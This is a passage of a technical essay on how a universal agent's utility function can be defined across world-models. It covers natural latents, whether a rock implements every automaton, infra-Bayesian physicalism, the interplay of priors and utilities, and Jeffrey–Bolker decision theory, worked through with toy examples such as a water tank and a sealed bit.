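- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$.

Two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and either region alone is enough to estimate it very precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other. These two properties make the temperature approximately a natural latent.

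Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy. In the exact case the argument is short:

1. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$, and the results always agree.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
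3. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since the two are trivially independent once either is known. If Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Two natural latents for the same pair of parts therefore always determine each other, so they differ only in their labels.

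The theorem still holds approximately if the conditions do. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly and either part of the observations leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most $2\varepsilon$ bits. In the water tank example, the tank is full or empty with equal probability, and each gauge reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The two parts of the observations are two batches of readings.

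| Readings per batch | Uncertainty about the tank after one batch | Largest uncertainty given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.938 bits |
| 3 | 0.138 bits | 0.275 bits |
| 9 | 0.005 bits | 0.009 bits |

Before any readings, the uncertainty about whether Alice's variable is "full" or "empty" is 1 bit. The theorem guarantees almost nothing with one reading per batch, but with nine, any model that fully explains the connection between the batches must contain a variable that almost determines the value of Alice's variable.

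### The bias of the urn

The coin program and the urn program store different things, but over the infinite sequence of percepts they share a natural latent, the long-run fraction of 1s. This fraction is the same for the percepts at odd steps as for those at even steps, and the two sets of percepts are independent given the fraction.

A utility function could therefore depend on whether the long-run share is above 1/2, and this condition would mean the same thing in both programs. A continuous instrumental reward can't make this distinction. The drawback is that an agent could only ever estimate the share from the percepts so far.

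Wentworth and Lorell calculate a finite version in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in each batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. A direct estimate gives about 0.04 bits. In the urn program, the contents of the urn after the first batch explain the connection between the batches. They also determine the first majority exactly, because they show how many draws of each kind there were.

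### Where the guarantee runs out

If both parts consist of percepts, an exact natural latent is a function of the percepts. Deterministic programs that return the same percepts then give it the same value, so the within-class weights no longer matter. But utility is then history-based, and the problem of forged percepts returns. A program with a tank and a program with a device that fakes the gauge readings can both contain a variable that explains the readings. The theorem guarantees that Alice can translate that variable, but it doesn't guarantee that the variable represents water.

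A sealed bit is not a natural latent, because neither part of the observations reveals it. If Alice added the bit to her latent, the latent could still satisfy mediation but would lose redundancy, and Bob's model is not guaranteed to contain the bit. The same is true of the colony beyond the horizon.

The latent also depends on how the agents divide the observations. Suppose there are four bits, where the first two are always equal, the last two are always equal, and the two pairs are independent. If Alice and Bob put one bit from each pair in each part, the natural latent consists of both shared values. If they put the first pair in one part and the second in the other, the parts are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on a division, and picture the parts as separate in time or space.

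For some observations, no natural latent exists. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin toss and let $X_2$ match it with probability 0.9. All four combinations can occur, so a function of $X_1$ that always equals a function of $X_2$ must be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the two tosses usually match. Alice can use $X_1$ as her latent and Bob can use $X_2$, but each latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other. A designer can then define utility on the observations, which both models contain, or on a latent in one model, which may have no counterpart in the other.

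Wentworth and Lorell argue that such failures are uncommon for the concepts people use. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the likely meanings, and separately trained neural networks often develop similar internal representations. This is good evidence that everyday concepts such as temperature carry over between minds, but much weaker evidence about universal agents, which also consider programs in which the gauge readings are fake.

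The theorem also takes the probabilities of the observations as fixed, but the agent's actions can change them. If the agent always painted the gauge, it would see only "full", and the tank level would stop being a natural latent. The designer would have to specify the actions under which the latent is defined, as with Hibbard's switch.

### A rock that runs every program

Different models may also share the computations that a world runs. If the colonists matter because of what goes on in their minds, it should make no difference whether a program simulates them on a tape or on a grid of cells. A utility function that depends on computations needs a rule for deciding which ones a system is running. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an obvious rule makes this question trivial.

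*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument. It considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can let $s_1$ be the set of its states during the first minute, $s_2$ the set during the second, and so on up to $s_7$. If we define A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

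Chalmers replies that the mapping describes only what happened, whereas running a program also involves what would have happened under different conditions. A system that implements the automaton must go from A to B whenever it is in A, even if its surroundings are slightly different. It must also have states for the parts of the automaton's table that this run never used, and the rock meets neither requirement.

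These requirements are easy to satisfy, however. Chalmers shows that a system with a reliable clock and a dial that can be set to any number implements every automaton that takes no inputs. To implement an automaton that takes inputs, a system needs the right outputs, a dial and a record of all its inputs. For example, one machine might always return zero, while another tests whether its input is prime and then returns zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second under a suitable mapping.

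A readout is meaningless if it can use any mapping at all. Suppose the program with the stuck gauge also keeps a log of the agent's actions. We can define a full tank as a log that contains the action "pump". The program then has a full tank whenever the equivalent working program does. More generally, the actions so far determine the state of any deterministic program, so a flexible enough readout can find the states of every equivalent program in any program that keeps a log. For the same reason, Hibbard's method of matching specifications to a learned model would need to restrict what counts as a match.

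Chalmers's restriction treats a state as a list of parts, such as the cells of a grid, and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The system must then behave correctly for every combination of values of those parts. Without the random errors, Hibbard's programs with $r$ and $w$ have the same organization in this sense, because we can relabel the hidden part without changing the others. The equivalent program that stores $r\oplus s$ has a different organization, because recovering $r$ requires looking at a second part, $s$.

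The restriction doesn't exclude every false implementation, because a system can satisfy it by copying its complete record into every part at each step. With three parts, the record triples in length at each step, so after 100 steps it is about $5\times10^{47}$ times as long. Chalmers points out that no realistic physical system could do this, but environment programs have unlimited tapes, so a universal agent has to consider programs that do. Chalmers suggests also requiring that a uniform causal mechanism underlie each transition, but leaves open how to state this requirement.

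Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* also rejects the requirement about what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that a machine never uses during a run changes which automaton the machine implements, but it seems odd that this could change what the machine experiences. Shagrir raises a different problem with Chalmers's account, which allows a single system to implement several automata at once. Even with a good definition of implementation, one program may therefore contain several candidate minds, and the designer of a utility function has to decide whether to count them all.

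*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that the claim that a rock can implement any program fails because of how it maps the rock's states to the program's steps. A list of consecutive whole numbers could also "implement" any program if the number $N$ corresponds to step $N$, but such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation. Someone has to run the program to write the mapping, so the rock does none of the computation.

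### Finding computations through ignorance

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, an agent judges whether a program is running by whether the physical world depends on the program's output, rather than by mapping physical states to program steps. The underlying method, which Kosoy explains in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

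The rule for finding computations, the bridge transform, works roughly as follows:

1. Take a list of programs whose outputs the agent doesn't know. Each way of assigning outputs to all of them is one way that mathematics might turn out.
2. A hypothesis states which assignments can occur with which physical states, and with what probabilities.
3. For a given physical state, check which outputs could be different without contradicting the hypothesis.
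4. If a program's output could not be different, the physical state reveals it, and the program counts as running.

Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on exactly when a certain program returns 1. If the lamp is on, the output can't be 0, so the program is running. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is off whatever the program returns, so the program need not be running.

When a display depends only partly on a program's output, its statistics limit the probability that the program is not running. Suppose the display shows 1 with probability 0.9 if the program returns 1, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 0. A device would produce the same statistics if it showed the program's output 70% of the time and otherwise ignored the program, showing 1 in two-thirds of those remaining cases. The probability that the program is not running is therefore at most 0.3. In general, the limit is 1 minus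 the total variation distance between the display's distributions for the two outputs, which here is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

This rule separates the two machines that always return zero. If the agent doesn't know whether some large number is prime, the internal state of the machine that tests the number depends on the answer. The other machine's state doesn't, even if that machine has a dial and a complete record of its inputs. Putnam's mapping can't change this, because any information about primes would be in the mapping, not in the machine.

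Re-encoding the physical state doesn't matter either. If we swap "on" and "off" throughout the hypothesis, the lamp still reveals the same output. The outputs of computations and the facts about them that the world reveals therefore form a single domain for utility, shared by all hypotheses whatever their physics. To value diamonds, a designer would choose a theory of physics that defines them and assign utility to simulated histories that contain diamonds, counting a history only if the world runs the computation that produces it. Two definitions of diamond might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition.

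The rule depends on what the agent knows. If a hypothesis already includes the answer to 7 × 9, no other output is consistent with it, and the computation counts as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the world, so the world does contain the fact. This is reasonable for facts an agent has worked out, but it means two agents with different knowledge can disagree about which programs are running until they account for each other's knowledge.

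The theory also can't simply be added to the universal mixture. Under a single probability distribution, changing a program's output generally changes the distribution and so contradicts the hypothesis, which would make nearly every program count as running. To avoid this, the agent must be ignorant in a way that leaves several distributions possible.

### What monotonicity costs

In the original theory, the bridge transform can show that a program must be running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program. An agent that also assumes the worst therefore can't treat any computation as bad in itself.

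Suppose a happy simulation is worth 10, a tormented one is worth −100, and pressing a button starts both. If the agent doesn't press the button, the worst case is that the torment is already running unseen and the happy simulation is not, for a total of −100. If it presses the button, both are running, for a total of −90. The agent compares worst cases, so it presses the button. An agent that could rule out unseen torment would compare 0 with −90 and not press it.

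Kosoy and Appel call this constraint the monotonicity principle. Under it, running more computations can never make the outcome worse, so the destruction of everything is the worst possible outcome and adding a separate world can never do harm. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome. They acknowledge that people's preferences seem to violate the principle, since we can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Among other responses, they consider accepting the principle, or treating human preferences as those of agents who don't fully regard themselves as part of the physical world.

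A later version of the theory removes the constraint by using a "conservative bridge transform". The transform starts from the possibilities in which the world reveals as little about programs' outputs as the hypothesis allows, so the agent no longer has to assume that unseen torment is running. In the button example, the agent would compare 0 with −90.

Kosoy and Appel originally rejected a similar change. In their theory, a more detailed description of the same world can only narrow the agent's uncertainty about which programs are running. If the agent assumes that no program runs without a visible effect, a more detailed description can contradict that assumption, and they expected this to interfere with learning. Removing monotonicity gives the agent more humanlike preferences, but its judgements may then depend on how detailed its hypotheses are.

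### The weights that remain

A common domain for utility doesn't determine how likely each hypothesis is. An agent in this theory learns by searching a hypothetical universe for places where its own source code is running. The inputs the code receives there are what the agent should expect to observe. Two universes can give the code identical inputs and run different computations elsewhere, so the agent still needs a prior to weigh them. Kosoy and Appel propose a preference for simple hypotheses but leave the prior's exact form for later work.

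Describing the world from outside the agent changes which hypotheses are simple. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an agent's camera. An agent like AIXI can briefly describe a world in which physics changes once every pixel is black, because pixels are part of its basic vocabulary. A hypothesis about particles and fields would first have to specify that particular camera, which makes the same change in physics much more complicated to describe.

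The same reasoning counts against Eraser, the program that deletes whatever can no longer affect the agent, because a hypothesis that describes the universe from outside must specify which object is the agent. If this takes a description as long as the agent's source code, the extra length could be millions of bits, far more than a modest change of reference machine could offset. If a short index is enough, the extra length could be closer to Hutter's 111 bits for locating one person. This change of viewpoint does not help determine the sealed bit, since the agent is described the same way whether the box contains a 0 or a 1.

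## Treating the prior and the utility function as one choice

An agent that describes the world from outside itself still needs weights for the two values of the sealed bit. Some writers deny that choosing these weights is a problem. Mennen's agent multiplies each program's weight by its utility, and its decisions depend only on the products. On this view, the weights are no more arbitrary than the utilities, which a designer has to choose anyway.

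In the bet on the sealed bit, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of 0 on the machine $U$ and 1 to 8 on $V$. A designer who has to use $V$ can restore the choices made on $U$ by changing what a correct bet is worth:

| Bit | $U$: weight × value | $V$, same values | $V$, adjusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/9 × 1 = 8/9 | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 | 1/9 × 8 = 8/9 |
| 1 | 1/9 × 1 = 1/9 | 8/9 × 1 = 8/9 | 8/9 × 1/8 = 1/9 |

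The agents in the first and third cases make the same choices, so someone who saw only those choices could not tell that the agents have different beliefs and values.

### Gliders in every universe

Squark (2015), in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, arrived at a version of this view while looking for a utility function that applies to every possible universe. Squark represents a universe as an infinite sequence of bits and utility as a bounded function of that sequence. A universal mixture without actions weights the sequences. The agent follows updateless decision theory, so it chooses in advance how to respond to each possible observation and doesn't revise the weights after observing.

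The example starts in the Game of Life, a simulated universe made of a grid of cells, each live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that travels across the grid. The agent lives in this universe and wants as many gliders as possible, but values later ones less.

Squark chooses an encoding that matches every history of the grid with exactly one sequence of bits, so that the agent can look for gliders elsewhere. Many of these histories break the rules of the game. The extended utility function therefore counts gliders only among cells that obey the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

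In the comments, Squark compares three encodings. The last uses a running XOR, in which a cell is live if the bits so far contain an odd number of 1s.

| Encoding | Cells that the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 describe | Bits for the cells live, dead, live, live |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | live, dead, live, live | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Inverted | dead, live, dead, dead | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Running exclusive or | live, live, dead, live | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

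The same history becomes a different sequence under each encoding, and the mixture may give those sequences different probabilities. Squark argues that changing the encoding alters probabilities by a factor of at most about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that converts one encoding into the other. This is the invariance theorem's argument again, with the converter as the interpreter. A 10-bit converter limits the factor to about 1,000. Squark also expects the agent's actions to affect the number of gliders in much the same way under all three encodings.

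### Whether evidence can correct the factor

A commenter thought $2^K$ was rather large. Squark replied that different universal machines disagree by similar factors, which become negligible for an agent with a lot of evidence. The commenter objected that the factor is harmless in prediction, where it causes at most $K$ errors, but that here it applies to utilities, "which you can't get evidence for or against".

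The commenter then described an encoding that controls the agent by making it take a chosen silly action after each observation. The silly action is nearly always best in some of the histories that contain the observation, and an encoding can assign the most probable sequences to those histories. Squark accepted that the prior depends on the encoding in this way, but answered that the encoding would have to be about as complex as a universal machine that produced the same silly behaviour. Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic prior that such machines exist and need not be very complex, so Squark's reply establishes only that encodings are no worse than machines.

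The objection is right about gliders that the agent never sees. If an encoding makes a swarm of gliders a thousand times too probable, a modest number of percepts will correct the error as long as the swarm is visible. The agent cannot observe a swarm in a sealed region, so the factor of a thousand remains in every decision that affects that swarm.

In a follow-up, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), Squark tried to make the choice of encoding matter less by using many encodings at once. When the agent adopts a physical theory $T$, the theory may describe the universe in a different encoding from the one that the utility function expects. Squark therefore adds up the utilities under all the converters $r$ in a set of programs that are cheap to run. Apart from a constant for the universes in which $T$ is false, expected utility is roughly

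$$\sum_r 2^{-\ell(r)}\,\mathbb{E}_T[u(r(x))]$$

where $x$ is the universe as $T$ encodes it. Squark expects the correct converter to dominate the agent's decisions. This is plausible for the Game of Life, because wrong converters produce histories that break its rules. After inversion, for example, an empty region looks like a solid block of live cells that never die, although a live cell with eight live neighbours should die at the next step.

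A sealed bit follows no rule that could show a converter to be wrong. If a program that copies the bit is 2 bits long and one that inverts it is 5, the two readings get weights of 1/4 and 1/32, or 8 to 1. Another machine could reverse those lengths, and the agent would then mostly value bets on the opposite bit. Summing over the readings therefore replaces the choice between them with weights that depend on the machine.

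### A change of machine as a change of values

The idea that prior and utility are one choice came up in a separate exchange under Squark's first post. Squark had argued that without some penalty for remote places, utility would depend mostly on Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance. Another commenter agreed that some penalty was needed, but asked why it should depend on how easy a place is to describe. In a universe that lasts forever, the moment 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning has a short description, but it is hard to see why that moment should matter more than others of a similar age. The commenter suggested that complexity might only limit how much a finite being can care about something, not determine how much the being should care.

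Squark answered that one could imagine other universes simulating each universe many times, with more simulations of the parts that are easy to locate. The commenter didn't follow this, so Squark described a universal machine that runs on random bits and whose outputs are the universes. Stretches of history with short descriptions would then often appear at the beginning of an output.

The commenter asked which universal machine this was, and why only its output should count. A machine that outputs a stretch of history starting at 3^^^3 seconds must first compute all the earlier history. An agent that also valued this hidden computation would give the output a much smaller share of its concern.

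Squark replied to the first question that one could treat only the product of utility and prior weight as meaningful, a position Squark credited to the writer Coscott. On this view, changing the machine means changing the utility function. The same answer can also be applied to the second question, since whether to value hidden computation becomes part of the agent's values too.

Squark noted that this freedom is limited, because computable utility functions cannot remove the prior's bias toward places that are easy to define, although arbitrary bounded ones can offset much of it. The choice of machine therefore still affects what an agent with a computable utility function can value.

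### Dollars and yen

Decision theorists call utility state-dependent if the same prize is worth different amounts in different states of the world. Health insurance, for example, is a bet on the buyer's future health, and money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill. When utility is state-dependent, a person's preferences among bets don't determine the probabilities they assign to the states.

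Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) illustrate this with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities*, and two states are enough to show how it works. Tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. Someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays \$1 in the first case and a ticket that pays \$1 in the second. Two accounts fit this preference:

| Assumption | Probability of 100 yen | Probability of 200 yen | Value of \$1 at 100 yen | Value of \$1 at 200 yen |
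|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar is worth the same in both states | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A yen is worth the same in both states | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second account, each ticket has an expected value of 2/3, so the person is again indifferent. A bet that pays $x$ dollars in the first state and $y$ in the second is worth $(x+y)/2$ in the first account and $2(x+y)/3$ in the second. Both accounts therefore rank all such bets in the same order, so the person's choices among them can't show whether the first state has probability 1/2 or 2/3.

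For Mennen's agent the states are programs. Let $w(p)$ be the weight of program $p$, let $w'(p)$ be any other positive weights, and define

$$u'(p,a_{1:m})\;=\;\frac{w(p)}{w'(p)}\,u(p,a_{1:m})$$

Then $w'(p)\,u'(p,a_{1:m})$ equals $w(p)\,u(p,a_{1:m})$ for every program and every sequence of actions. Evidence rules out the same programs under both sets of weights, so the agent makes the same choices after every history. The new utility is still bounded if the ratio of weights has an upper limit, as it does for machines with interpreters that preserve the relevant states.

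The usual way to recover probabilities is to assume that some prize has the same value in every state. For example, if we assume that a correct bet is worth 1 whatever the bit is, the agent's bets imply odds of 8 to 1. But the person with the tickets could assume that either dollars or yen have the same value in every state, and their choices fit both assumptions equally well.

### Forecasts and values

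The formula for $u'$ applies to all programs, including ones that an experiment would separate. Treating the prior and the utility function as one choice for those programs erases a useful distinction between what someone expects and what they care about. Someone who cares only about worlds where tomorrow is dry leaves their umbrella at home, and so does someone who is certain that tomorrow will be dry. If it rains, only the second person was wrong about the weather. We therefore have good reason to keep weights and values separate where forecasts can fail.

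Within an equivalence class there are no competing forecasts, so the proposal is more attractive there. When expected utility is split by class, the within-class weights $s_p$ appear only in the inner sum, which we can treat as a utility function in its own right:

$$F(C,a_{1:m})\;=\;\sum_{p\in C}s_p\,u(p,a_{1:m})$$

This is a utility function on behaviours, so a designer could write $F$ directly without mentioning internal states. For the sealed bit, $F$ would assign 8/9 to betting on 0 and 1/9 to betting on 1, and exchanging codes would make no difference. Unlike the averaged utility $\bar u$, which depends on the whole prior, $F$ contains only weights that evidence could never change.

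But $F$ expresses a preference for one bet over the other, whereas the designer wanted the agent to bet correctly. Even in a world where the bit is 1, $F$ assigns 8/9 to betting on 0, which is the wrong bet.

The same applies to the colony ship. Two people might decline to launch it for different reasons. One believes in Eraser, the program that deletes whatever can no longer affect the agent. The other believes that the colonists will live but cares very little about them. If only the product of the prior and the utility function has meaning, there is no difference between these two people. Yet most people would argue with the first about physics and with the second about ethics.

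A prior that looks harmless can also seem harsh when its weights measure concern instead of belief. If simplicity measures how much people matter, someone in a world whose program is 20 bits longer matters about a millionth as much. Benya (2014) resists such a steep scale in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. A comment under the post considers caring in proportion to complexity on a universal machine "we would consider simple", so how much each person counts would still depend on someone's judgement about which machines are simple.

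A designer who rejects the scale can choose another one, because a weighted sum of bounded utilities converges for any weights with a finite total. For example, the $n$th program on a list could have weight $1/n^2$, which falls much more slowly than $2^{-n}$. But then the order of the list determines each program's weight, so the designer has to defend that order as a statement of what is valuable.

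### The worst case over all weights

Someone unwilling to choose within-class weights, either as beliefs or as values, could return to the worst-case rule. That rule left the agent indifferent between the two bets on the sealed bit, and in more complex examples it can make the agent indifferent between all policies.

If the weights in a class can be anything, they can put nearly everything on its worst member. The value of a policy $\pi$ after history $h$ is therefore

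$$\sum_C P(C\mid h)\,\inf_{p\in C}u(p,a^{\pi C})$$

where $\inf$ is the greatest lower bound. Let utility range from 0 to 1, and let every class contain a program whose readout always gives 0, whatever the agent does. Every term is then 0, so every policy has value 0.

This already happens in the one-step tank example. The working program and the one with the stuck gauge form a class with probability 5/7, and the program with the dead pump and accurate gauge forms its own class with probability 2/7. In the worst member of each class, the tank is empty even after pumping. Pumping is therefore worth 0, the same as painting the gauge, although it was worth 4/7 under the original weights.

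Such programs are easy to construct for many readouts. One can rewrite any program to calculate the gauge readings in a form the readout doesn't detect, then add an unconnected empty tank in a form it does detect. The percepts stay the same, but the readout detects an empty tank. A utility function on behaviours prevents this, but then the within-class weights have no effect, so they don't need a worst-case rule.

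A designer could limit the pessimism by choosing reference weights for each class and letting the worst case control only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class's probability. If the worst member always has utility 0, the value of a policy is $1-\varepsilon$ times its expected utility under the reference weights. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, pumping is worth 0.9 × 4/7, or about 0.51, and painting is still worth 0. For every $\varepsilon$ below 1, policies therefore rank exactly as they would under the reference weights alone, so the rule depends on the arbitrary weights it was meant to replace.

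Another option is to minimize regret, the gap between a policy's expected utility and the best any policy could achieve with the same weights. This works well in the tank example because pumping has no regret under any weights, while painting can have a regret of up to 5/7.

But a full class may also contain, for each possible next action, a program whose readout gives 0 if the agent takes that action and 1 otherwise. For any deterministic policy, the worst weights then select the programs that give 0 for its next action, so its regret is 1 and all deterministic policies are tied again.

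Worst-case reasoning is more useful when the hypotheses limit what can go wrong. Kosoy explains in an AXRP interview (2021) that infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, and the agent assumes the worst only about what is open. Wyeth and Hutter's version applies worst-case reasoning only to the missing probability in semimeasures. For a sealed bit, a designer would still have to decide which probabilities a hypothesis leaves open.

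### Utilities on events

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory that doesn't need complete states of the world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, recommends it as an alternative to utility functions on physical configurations of the universe. An agent assigns a probability $P$ and a value $V$ to events, such as "the tank is full", which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". For two events that can't both happen, the values must satisfy

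$$V(A\text{ or }B)\;=\;\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

In this theory, a world would be an event specific enough to settle every question. No such event has to exist, and the axioms assume that every event can be divided further. The agent therefore doesn't need to assign utility to a program's complete internal state. The theory also treats events about tanks and events about quarks the same way, so the agent can value a full tank without a function that calculates the tank's level from the smallest parts of the world.

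The theory also allows preferences that no computable function on worlds can express. In one of Demski's examples, an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If it never presses the button, no finite part of its history can show this, so a program that looked for the press would run forever. The agent, however, needs only a probability that it will ever press the button.

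Suppose that this probability starts at 1/2, with 1/4 for a press at the first step, 1/8 for the second, and so on. After three steps without a press, this probability has fallen to 1/9, and the agent's expected utility has fallen from 0 to about −7.8. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses immediately.

A review under Demski's post gives a case where this fails. A random program starts running, and someone presses the button if and when the program halts. An algorithm can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of history, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed. That probability is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program halts, which is uncomputable. The reviewer also points out that a complete theory would have to specify the language of the events and how their values change with observations.

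If an agent predicts with programs, the language has to connect events to programs. To calculate the probability that the tank is full, the agent must know which programs contain a full tank, and that requires a readout. The readout can be vaguer than before because it only has to recognize the events the agent values, not the rest of the program's state.

Even with a suitable language, the designer must still assign odds to the sealed bit. The event "the agent bets on 0" divides into a case where the bit is 0, with value 1, and a case where it is 1, with value 0. By the averaging rule, the value of the bet is the probability that the bit is 0. Odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 8 both satisfy the rule. The designer could leave the bit out of the language, but then the agent couldn't value a correct bet.

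Giving up worlds also makes it harder to separate beliefs from values. Schwarz observes in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the value of an event changes when the agent learns which of the ways it could be true is more likely. Schwarz factors out beliefs by looking at maximally specific propositions. If every event can be divided further, no such propositions exist, and every value depends on some probabilities.

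Preferences among events may not fix the probabilities either. Demski's *Probability is real, and value is complex* describes some "wiggle room" between probability and preference. For instance, let all values lie between −1 and 1, and let the event that is certain to happen have value 0. Define new probabilities and values by

$$P'(A)=P(A)\left(1+\tfrac12V(A)\right),\qquad V'(A)=\frac{V(A)}{1+\tfrac12V(A)}$$

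An event with probability 1/2 and value 1 then gets probability 3/4 and value 2/3. Its negation, with probability 1/2 and value −1, gets probability 1/4 and value −2. The new numbers still satisfy the averaging rule, and the ranking of events is unchanged because $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does.

This is less freedom than Mennen's agent has, because each of that agent's programs could have its own factor. The Jeffrey–Bolker agent also ranks events it can't bring about, and the value it gives to "$A$ or $B$" depends on the odds between $A$ and $B$. Those rankings would constrain the odds for the sealed bit, but the agent's bets alone do not determine the rankings, so the designer would have to supply them.

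Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, which lets an agent update its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through bets. This only weakly constrains expectations about anything that no computation or observation settles. Demski notes that such an agent could put off a task forever while always expecting to do it eventually. A bet on the sealed bit never pays out, so the constraint gives no reason to prefer odds of 8 to 1 over 1 to 8.

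If the odds are partly values, an agent might still improve them by reflection. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to agents that refine their values as well as their beliefs. A standard theorem says that free information never lowers expected utility, and they prove an analogous result for refining values. This weakens the objection that nothing can correct a utility function. An agent could reflect on how much it cares about sealed boxes, or about people in complicated worlds, and expect to benefit. But the starting point for this reflection includes the agent's present weights, and reflecting on values gives no evidence about whether the bit is 0 or 1.
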